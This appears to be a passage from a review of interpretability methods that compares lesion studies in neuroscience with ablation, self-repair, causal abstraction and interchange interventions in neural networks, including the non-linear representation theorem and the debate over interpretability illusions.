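To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC in other birds while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped sharply, and some of the birds' first songs afterwards were badly distorted. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely recovered. Silencing Nif had therefore disrupted song by disturbing HVC. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons then became easier to excite, making up for the lost input. They simulated HVC as a chain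 of neurons that fire in sequence. Without Nif's input, the simulated songs slowed down or stopped early until the neurons adjusted, much as the real birds' songs had before they recovered. This supports the explanation but doesn't exclude others.

Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in rats they had trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug ruined the skill, but rats in an earlier study could still perform it after permanent lesions there. One rat that had both treatments failed under the drug but succeeded ten days after the lesion.

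Otchy and colleagues distinguish two ways a behaviour can depend on an area. An area is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and cannot get elsewhere. It is permissive if the behaviour needs the area to be active at the time but gets no essential information from it. Nif appears to be permissive for the adult song, but it may be instructive for other purposes, because young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

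Permanent lesions are not always the better test, because a circuit can recover by changing how it works. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) reports that permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in HVC severely disrupted songbirds' singing for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as before, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that the original song didn't depend on those neurons.

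### When removal changes nothing

The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two structures in the primate brain, can each trigger rapid eye movements, and both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, reports that animals have only temporary trouble making these movements after losing one of the structures, but lasting trouble after losing both. A researcher who destroyed one structure at a time, and tested the animals after they had recovered, could wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

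In language models, this kind of compensation is called self-repair. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small were the first known example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across several families of models on ordinary text. They began with a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct token's score without going through later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the score:

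$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this needs no backup component. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$, which is larger when the stream is larger. Replacing an important head usually shrinks the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes,

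$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling could explain about 30% of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of the components that account for the rest were already active, counteracting the component that was removed. The numbers in the example above fit this account as well as they fit one in which backup components become active only when something fails. If a head adds 0.5 and a later component responds by subtracting 0.3, removing the head removes both effects and the score falls by 0.2. It would fall by the same amount if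 a backup had become active and supplied 0.3.

An ordinary ablation cannot separate these accounts, because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried more than half of the model's verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of doses $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the neurons' normal activity, −1 is their activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. For each later component $r$ they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the verdict. A reserve component should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. The researchers found something closer to a straight line:

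$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. They call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

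Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation for self-repair, but they have not shown that it is the only one. They selected the 81 components for having weights that favour words for truth or falsehood, so the sample may not be typical. An earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023), found more than one mechanism. Two heads that suppress names accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the Name Movers were removed, and the backup heads worked differently. Still, the gradual doses are an improvement on ablation, and they let researchers test claims about backup.

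Testing every combination of parts is rarely practical. Even the 6502 has more than six million pairs of transistors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search that requires fewer tests. It removes a set of components that are already suspected, then looks for other components whose removal now does more damage than it would in the intact model. This can show that a component matters when others are missing, even if removing it alone has no effect.

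### Choosing between candidate functions

Once researchers have ruled out side effects and compensation and are confident that a behaviour depends on a part, they still have to decide which operation the part performs. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, identifies two ways neuroscientists do this.

One is to rely on earlier research. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory marked the neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while a mouse explored a new box. The researchers then used light to reactivate those neurons while the mouse received shocks in a different box. When the mouse returned to the first box, where it had received no shocks, it froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the neurons stored a memory of that box. Mace points out that the researchers chose the dentate gyrus because earlier studies had located memories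 there, and that they took the function from those studies too. The result fits at least six functions that neuroscientists have proposed for the dentate gyrus. For example, the neurons might store the memory, or they might only hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex.

The other way is subtractive analysis, in which researchers start with several candidate functions and try to eliminate some. Mace describes doing this by looking for results that rule out a candidate, varying the task while studying the same part, or comparing different parts across tasks.

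Bernier and colleagues used the first two forms to study whether the dentate gyrus helps mice to acquire fear memories, to retrieve them, or both. Inhibiting it during training showed that mice need it to acquire the memories. Inhibiting it later, in the box where the shocks had occurred, didn't prevent retrieval, which suggested that it has no role in retrieval. The researchers then let some mice explore a similar but harmless box before training. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, mice that had not explored the harmless box froze too much in it, while mice that had explored it froze too little in the dangerous box. A general failure of retrieval would only reduce freezing, so the pattern fits the more specific role of telling similar places apart.

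When researchers take a function from earlier work, a successful experiment may support rival functions just as well. Subtractive analysis is better because it sets up experiments in which the candidate functions would produce different results. But it also depends on earlier research for its candidates, which may not include the right one. Neuroscientists also can't hold the rest of a circuit fixed while they change one part. Mace thinks that standard fear tests are often too simple to distinguish the candidates, and recommends varying them more, even if that makes results somewhat harder to compare between laboratories.

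This also helps explain why the lesions of the 6502 revealed so little. Jonas and Kording had no candidate functions to eliminate. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them.

### Five principles and a test of organisation

Hu and colleagues combine lessons like these from neuroscience and AI into a set of principles for inferring mechanisms. They start with a general warning that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. For example, the result of swapping activity between inputs can change with the way the researcher corrupts the input. The five principles are:

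1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or whole populations, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode task variables from a population even after they exclude the neurons that respond selectively to those variables.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. To establish a role, state the operation, then predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. Interchange-intervention accuracy scores predictions of this kind.
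4. Distinguish the roles of individual parts from their organisation, meaning how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs or tasks, then reconsider whether the original choice of what to study was right.

The principles are sensible, but researchers must still choose which rival explanations to consider. Hu and colleagues' example for the fourth principle shows how much that choice matters. It comes from a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, in which mice had to plan a movement and then wait before making it. During the wait, activity in an area of motor cortex on each side of the brain predicts the movement. Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area on one side or both. The table gives the results expected under four possible organisations.

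| How the brain might keep the plan | Silencing one side | Silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own copy without help | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side needs the other to keep the plan | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |
| Either side can keep the plan and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
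| A different brain area keeps the plan and restores both sides | The silenced side recovers | Both sides recover |

After Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. After they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Only the third organisation predicts both results. Silencing only one side could not have distinguished it from the fourth, and the quick recovery might even have suggested that the area is unimportant. The fourth is still possible if the other brain area restores the plan slowly, which a longer wait could test.

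## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Finding out what one part of a network does is a step towards showing that the whole network carries out a particular algorithm. The obvious test is whether the network's states correspond to the algorithm's states, but around 1990 two philosophers argued that almost anything passes this test. AI researchers have recently run into a version of the same problem.

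### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving from one state to the next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. In its simplest form, which covers automata that receive no input, it has three premises:

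1. An object implements an automaton if someone can map its physical states to the automaton's states so that each physical state causes one that maps to the state the rules require next.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
3. The map may group physical states in any way at all.

Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock passes through physical states $s_1$ to $s_7$. If we label the odd-numbered states "A" and the even-numbered states "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like an automaton that alternates between A and B. Because the rock's physical states never repeat, other labels would make it match any other automaton.

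John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). As Chalmers summarises the argument, a wall could count as running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation, so whether something computes depends on the observer. If Putnam and Searle are right, whether a circuit implements an algorithm depends only on how somebody chooses to label it.

### Why counterfactuals are not enough

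Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock did on one occasion. An implementation must also support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock does not meet this requirement. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a state with no label. Nothing in the rock corresponds to any rules the automaton has for states it never visits on a given run, such as "go from C to D".

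In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop answers Chalmers by claiming that every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton passes through on one run, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers can accept this, because he and Bishop disagree over whether such a sequence is enough. It clearly isn't enough for someone who wants to know what a circuit does on inputs nobody has tried.

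However, Chalmers also found that requiring counterfactuals excludes little. With suitable labels, any object with a "clock" and a "dial" implements every automaton that has no input. A clock is a part that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part with many positions that stays where it is set. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each position of the dial provides another series of states, which can stand for the states the automaton didn't visit.

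Automata with inputs are only a little harder to imitate. Suppose one machine always outputs 0, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing the second. The record puts it in a different physical state after every possible series of inputs, so there is always a state available to label as the corresponding state of the prime tester.

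Chalmers's solution is to treat each state as a combination of many variables that can change separately, as in real computations. Each variable should correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the computation's rules should hold for every combination of values. This excludes rocks and walls. The only unwanted systems that still qualify are those in which every part records the complete previous state of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger, so nothing like it could exist. Chalmers still thought that a good definition should exclude these systems in principle, but could not say exactly how.

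Chalmers also worried that requiring variables to occupy separate regions might be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable from place to place and still computes with it. But if any pattern across the whole system can count as a variable, the requirement no longer excludes anything. This problem is acute for neural networks, because training often spreads one variable over many neurons.

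### The algorithm as a causal graph

Researchers can test counterfactuals directly in an artificial network by setting any unit to any value and running the rest of the network. Causal abstraction builds on such interventions. It is the formal relation in which a network and an algorithm respond alike to corresponding interventions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this relation as an account of what implementation is.

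A standard example is the hierarchical equality task. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Psychologists have used the task to study abstract thought because it requires comparing two relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded.

If the objects are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

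$$P = [a = b], \qquad Q = [c = d], \qquad \text{answer} = [P = Q]$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. As a causal graph, the algorithm has arrows from $a$ and $b$ to $P$, from $c$ and $d$ to $Q$, and from $P$ and $Q$ to the answer. To intervene on $P$, a researcher ignores its incoming arrows, sets its value by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it.

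### One interchange by hand

The following network does the task for inputs of 0 and 1. It is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues present. It has four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, a-b), \quad h_2 = \max(0, b-a), \quad h_3 = \max(0, c-d), \quad h_4 = \max(0, d-c)$$

The next layer computes $y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$, and the network outputs "yes" if $y$ is 0. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0 when $a$ and $b$ are equal, and exactly one of them is 1 when $a$ and $b$ differ.

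The proposed alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $P$, which takes the value 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 otherwise. It assigns $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $Q$ in the same way. We test the map by running the network on the base input, but with $h_1$ and $h_2$ replaced by their values on the donor input.

| | $a, b, c, d$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | No |
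| Donor | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base after the swap | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention takes $P = 0$ from the donor and keeps $Q = 0$ from the base. These are equal, so the answer should be "yes", and the network gives that answer after the swap. This pair is a good test because the network answers "no" to both original inputs, so copying the donor's answer would not have produced "yes".

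To write interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as a formula, let $N(b_k \leftarrow d_k)$ be the network's output on base $b_k$ after the swap from donor $d_k$, and let $A(b_k \leftarrow d_k)$ be the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. For $n$ tests,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[\,N(b_k \leftarrow d_k) = A(b_k \leftarrow d_k)\,\big]$$

The 16 possible inputs make 256 pairs of base and donor. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the right output for all 256. If someone wrongly assigned $h_1$ alone to $P$, the swaps would succeed for 168 pairs, or 66%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would already score about 50%, so 66% is less of a partial success than it may look.

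The full definition covers the state of the whole algorithm as well as its output. Let $\tau$ translate the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Causal abstraction requires, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as intervening on the algorithm and running it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore divides the units into separate groups, one for each variable and one for units that play no part, and translates each group separately. The alignment map for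 the small network does this.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as matching. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would fit the network better. But Geiger and colleagues note that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still explain more, and it lets researchers describe the network's treatment of that pair as a mistake.

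### Variables spread across neurons

A trained network may have no group of neurons that corresponds to a single variable. Suppose two neurons have activities $n_1 = P + Q$ and $n_2 = P - Q$. If the base has $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$, its activities are (1, 1). If the donor has $P = 0$ and $Q = 1$, its activities are (1, −1). Replacing only the base's $P$ with the donor's should give $P = 0$ and $Q = 0$, so the activities should be (0, 0). But copying the first neuron's activity from the donor changes nothing, and copying the second's reproduces the donor's entire state.

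The solution is to change coordinates before swapping. Here $P = (n_1 + n_2)/2$ and $Q = (n_1 - n_2)/2$. A researcher can calculate these, replace $P$, and convert back to get (0, 0). In general, an alignment map $\phi$ is a reversible function that converts a layer's activity $h$ into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable under test. If $h_b$ and $h_d$ are the activities on the base and the donor, the swap puts the layer into the state

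$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\ \text{with the variable's numbers taken from}\ \phi(h_d)\big)$$

Distributed alignment search learns the map $\phi$ for a trained network. It keeps the network fixed, carries out many interchange interventions, and adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out pairs. Geiger and others tried this on a network trained on hierarchical equality. Groups of neurons did not match the algorithm, but rotating the activity in one layer revealed $P$ and $Q$.

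Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm *relative to a class of maps* if some map in that class makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network. Whether a network meets this definition depends heavily on the class, because the search for a map favors any map that produces the right outputs, even if the network never uses the variables the map defines.

### A map that does the computing

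Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that shows the danger. It computes $d_1 = [a = b]$ but doesn't use the result. It computes its output, $d_2$, separately, in one step from all four inputs, so it never compares $P$ with $Q$.

Define a map that sets $P = d_1$ and $Q = [d_1 = d_2]$. This gives the right value of $Q$ on every input, because $Q$ equals $P$ if the answer is "yes" and is the opposite of $P$ if it is "no". The inverse map sets $d_1 = P$ and $d_2 = [P = Q]$.

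With the same base and donor as before, $d_1$ is 1 and $d_2$ is 0 in the base, so the map gives $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$. Swapping in the donor's $P$ gives $P = 0$ and $Q = 0$. Reversing the map then sets $d_2$ to $[0 = 0]$, which is 1, and the circuit outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, so the accuracy is 100%. But $d_1$ still has no effect on the circuit's output. The map itself compares $P$ with $Q$ and overwrites $d_2$ with the result.

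A linear map, in which every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, could not define $Q$ this way, because no weighted sum of $d_1$ and $d_2$ equals $[d_1 = d_2]$. Without such a restriction, a perfect score can result from computation done by the map rather than by the network.

### The theorem of Sutter and colleagues

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. For any algorithm and any neural network that meet five conditions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts. The interventions are limited to values that the network reaches on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind, as they are in practice.

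| Condition | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | This holds for texts and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activity in every layer | It is almost certain for transformers with random weights, and 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network produced no duplicates |
| In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens |
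| The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network gives the right answers on the task | Few people would look for the algorithm otherwise |

The proof constructs the map in two stages. It first gives each activity pattern that real inputs produce a list of new numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input. There are always enough numbers because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. Since the input determines the value of every variable, any position on the list can represent any variable.

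The next stage deals with swaps. Suppose the first number in each list stands for $P$, and someone replaces its value for input 17 with its value for input 42. No input produces this mixed list, so the map can still send it to any unused pattern of activity. The algorithm computes its answer from $P$ on input 42 and $Q$ on input 17. By the third condition, some pattern of activity makes the network give that answer. Slightly different patterns give the same answer, so there are infinitely many, and each mixed list can have its own. Sutter and colleagues assign the patterns layer by layer, and the network then appears to follow the algorithm under every swap.

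This closely resembles the cheat that Chalmers could not exclude, in which every part of a system records everything. Chalmers could dismiss those systems because they would have to be larger than the universe. The theorem avoids that obstacle because a real number with unlimited decimal places can hold the whole record without getting any bigger. It also satisfies the demand for counterfactuals, at least for the allowed swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

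The theorem proves only that a map exists. The map in the proof depends on perfect knowledge of the network and is an extreme form of overfitting: it fits particular cases without capturing a general pattern. The theorem might be harmless if nobody could find such a map by training.

### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility. Each type of map goes with a hypothesis about how networks encode information.

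| Map | What it can do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pick out individual neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear | Rotate the space of activity | Variables lie along directions, or in flat subspaces, of that space |
| Non-linear | Bend and fold the space reversibly, using a second neural network | Variables may take any form |

They first trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, where each object was a list of four numbers. It answered more than 99% of questions correctly. With linear maps, the match to the algorithm that uses $P$ and $Q$ was good in the first layers but much worse in the third, perhaps because the network had already combined the two variables by then. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where in the network the variables were.

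They then tested untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible maps still reached more than 80% accuracy, although these networks had learned nothing about equality.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using the indirect-object task described earlier and Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. Their algorithm was simpler than the three steps that Wang and colleagues proposed. It has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two names to appear, and it outputs the other name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy to models with random weights, which could not do the task. The maps also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

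These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because even a random network responds differently to different sentences, and for each name, some pattern of activity will make the network output it. A sufficiently flexible map can learn to connect the responses to the patterns that produce each name.

As training progressed, simpler maps could score well. The model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly even before training and at every stage after that. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. A perfect score from the eight-layer map is therefore no evidence that the model has learned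 the algorithm, but the fact that simpler maps work after training does seem to reflect something the model learned.

Flexible maps also failed in some cases. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object, $a$, and works out everything else at the end. No map scored much above 50% for this algorithm on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored more than 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the function that the proof describes. A score near chance therefore doesn't refute the theorem, and it may reflect the map's limits more than the absence of the variable.

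### A test with a known answer

The most useful of these experiments for judging the method is one in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right algorithm, because they had trained the networks to use it. The task compares three pairs of objects. If $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are 1 when the first, second and third pairs match, the answer can be calculated in two ways:

- ($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)
- $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)

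The two formulas give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold one formula's variables in their second layer, and other networks to hold the other formula's variables there. They then tested both formulas on each kind of network.

| Formula the network was trained to use | Linear map, right formula | Linear map, wrong formula | Non-linear map, either formula |
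|---|---|---|---|
| ($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$) | Perfect | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
| $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$) | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the two algorithms. The wrong algorithm can still get a middling score, because the two predict the same output after many of the swaps. An accuracy of 75% therefore does not mean that a network implements three-quarters of an algorithm. A score has to be compared with the best rival algorithm's score, and even with a perfect score, several algorithms may fit the same network.

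The linear maps had an advantage here because the training procedure placed each variable in its own neurons, so even an identity map could locate it. Linear maps may do less well on networks trained differently.

### Which maps to allow

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode variables along directions or in flat subspaces. The hypothesis has some independent support. Units in a network calculate weighted sums, so information that a weighted sum can extract is readily available to the next layer. Researchers have also found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, board positions and grammar, among other things. Neuroscientists rely on a similar assumption when they use linear regression to relate brain recordings to computer models. Some neuroscientists think linear maps are too permissive,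 while others think they are too restrictive.

Csordás and colleagues found an exception to linear encoding. The small recurrent networks they trained to repeat a series of symbols encoded a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues call this patently non-linear, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Whether some other cases are exceptions depends on the definition of linear. Language models place the days of the week around a circle. Sutter and colleagues list this as evidence of non-linear encoding, but the circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out.

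When only linear maps are allowed, a failure to find one that works is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may not use the variable or may encode it non-linearly. When Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the three-pair task without imposing a formula, linear scores for the first formula rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while non-linear scores stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that the networks may have begun with a linear encoding and later replaced it, but they did not test this. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches, so finding a linear map that works isn't conclusive evidence either.

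Another response is to allow any map but count complexity against it. This assumes that a network encodes the variables it uses in a form that is simple to extract. Researchers who study probes have argued for years about the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, because a complex probe can memorise answers that the network does not represent. They have proposed comparing a probe's score with its score on an arbitrary control task, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors. None of these proposals settled the argument, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

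Comparing a trained network with a random one avoids part of the difficulty. If a map of a given complexity scores equally well on both networks, its score is not evidence about what the trained network learned. By this standard, the linear maps for Pythia are informative and the eight-layer maps are not. But the comparison does not show that the algorithm is correct. In some cases linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a linear map may itself be learning part of the task.

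Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map, because the map lets researchers control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and perhaps after more training. For example, if a child who can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces really uses $P$ and $Q$, the child should also manage with shapes and arrows, as long as they can tell "up" from "down". This approach assumes that the network handles new cases with the same internal variables as old ones, but it assumes nothing about the geometry of the encoding.

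One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this approach. Their main test on Pythia used new sentences but reused the names from training. When they tested on new names as well, they found no map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, even with very flexible maps. Huang and colleagues, whom Geiger and colleagues cite, found that locating variables with linear maps also helps predict whether a language model will answer correctly when the task changes slightly, for example when prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

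But success on new inputs is not always enough. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm almost perfectly even on freshly generated lists of random numbers. These lists were of the same kind as the training inputs, and the wrong formula gives the right answers to all of them. A more demanding test would use a map fixed in advance, inputs of a different kind, and swaps for which the two formulas predict different outputs.

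## When a successful intervention gives a false match

A direction is a weighted combination of units, and every pattern of activity has a position along it. If swapping activity along one direction changes the output as an algorithm predicts, researchers who allow only linear maps often conclude that the network uses that direction as the algorithm's variable. This inference fails when the swap connects parts of the network that do not normally interact.

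### Two halves of a false variable

A swap along a direction can change the output only if the base and the donor have different positions on it and moving along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources. The first can come from a disconnected direction, which separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and the second from a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has the same value on every normal input. Swapping along either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but swapping along a direction halfway between them can produce exactly the predicted output.

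Their example is a network with one input, $x$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and $h_3$ alone carries the signal, since $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Suppose the base is $x = 1$, with hidden activity (1, 0, 1), and the donor is $x = 5$, with (5, 0, 5). If we swap only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, the sum becomes 5 while the difference $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_3$ both stay at 1, so $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the donor's. The swap produced this match by using a difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which no input does. Looking only at the output could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network stores its input in $h_1 + h_2$.

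Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

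| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on these dimensions. The residual-stream direction's effect hardly depended on its disconnected part, which Makelov and colleagues defined as the part the Name Movers don't read. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original MLP direction, so the effect does not require anything the MLP learned.

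### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a direction the network does use can also have a disconnected part, because the activity that inputs produce can include patterns that later layers ignore. In the three-unit network, Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal. The swap from 1 to 5 then raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

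The general point is right, but this calculation is weak evidence for it. Removing part of the direction also shortens it. If we restore its length to 1, as the original test does, the swap gives 5 again. The same is true of the false direction $h_1 + h_2$, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and both calculations leave only that direction. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

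Wu and colleagues have a better argument about the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. A preference can halve without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important. Wu and colleagues also criticise a further experiment, which made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and may not work for any other pair.

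Both sides agree that GPT-2 small probably does not use the MLP to track name order. Wu and colleagues consider the low accuracy a failure to find anything, while Makelov and colleagues consider the partial success a warning. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might instead contain two real signals for name order that normally cancel out, and that the swap changes only one. They think this is unlikely because the effect persists with random weights, and because their argument predicts such a direction in almost any MLP between two communicating components. It would be odd if all those MLPs contained signals that cancelled exactly. This seems persuasive, although it assumes that heads and MLPs are the right parts to reason about.

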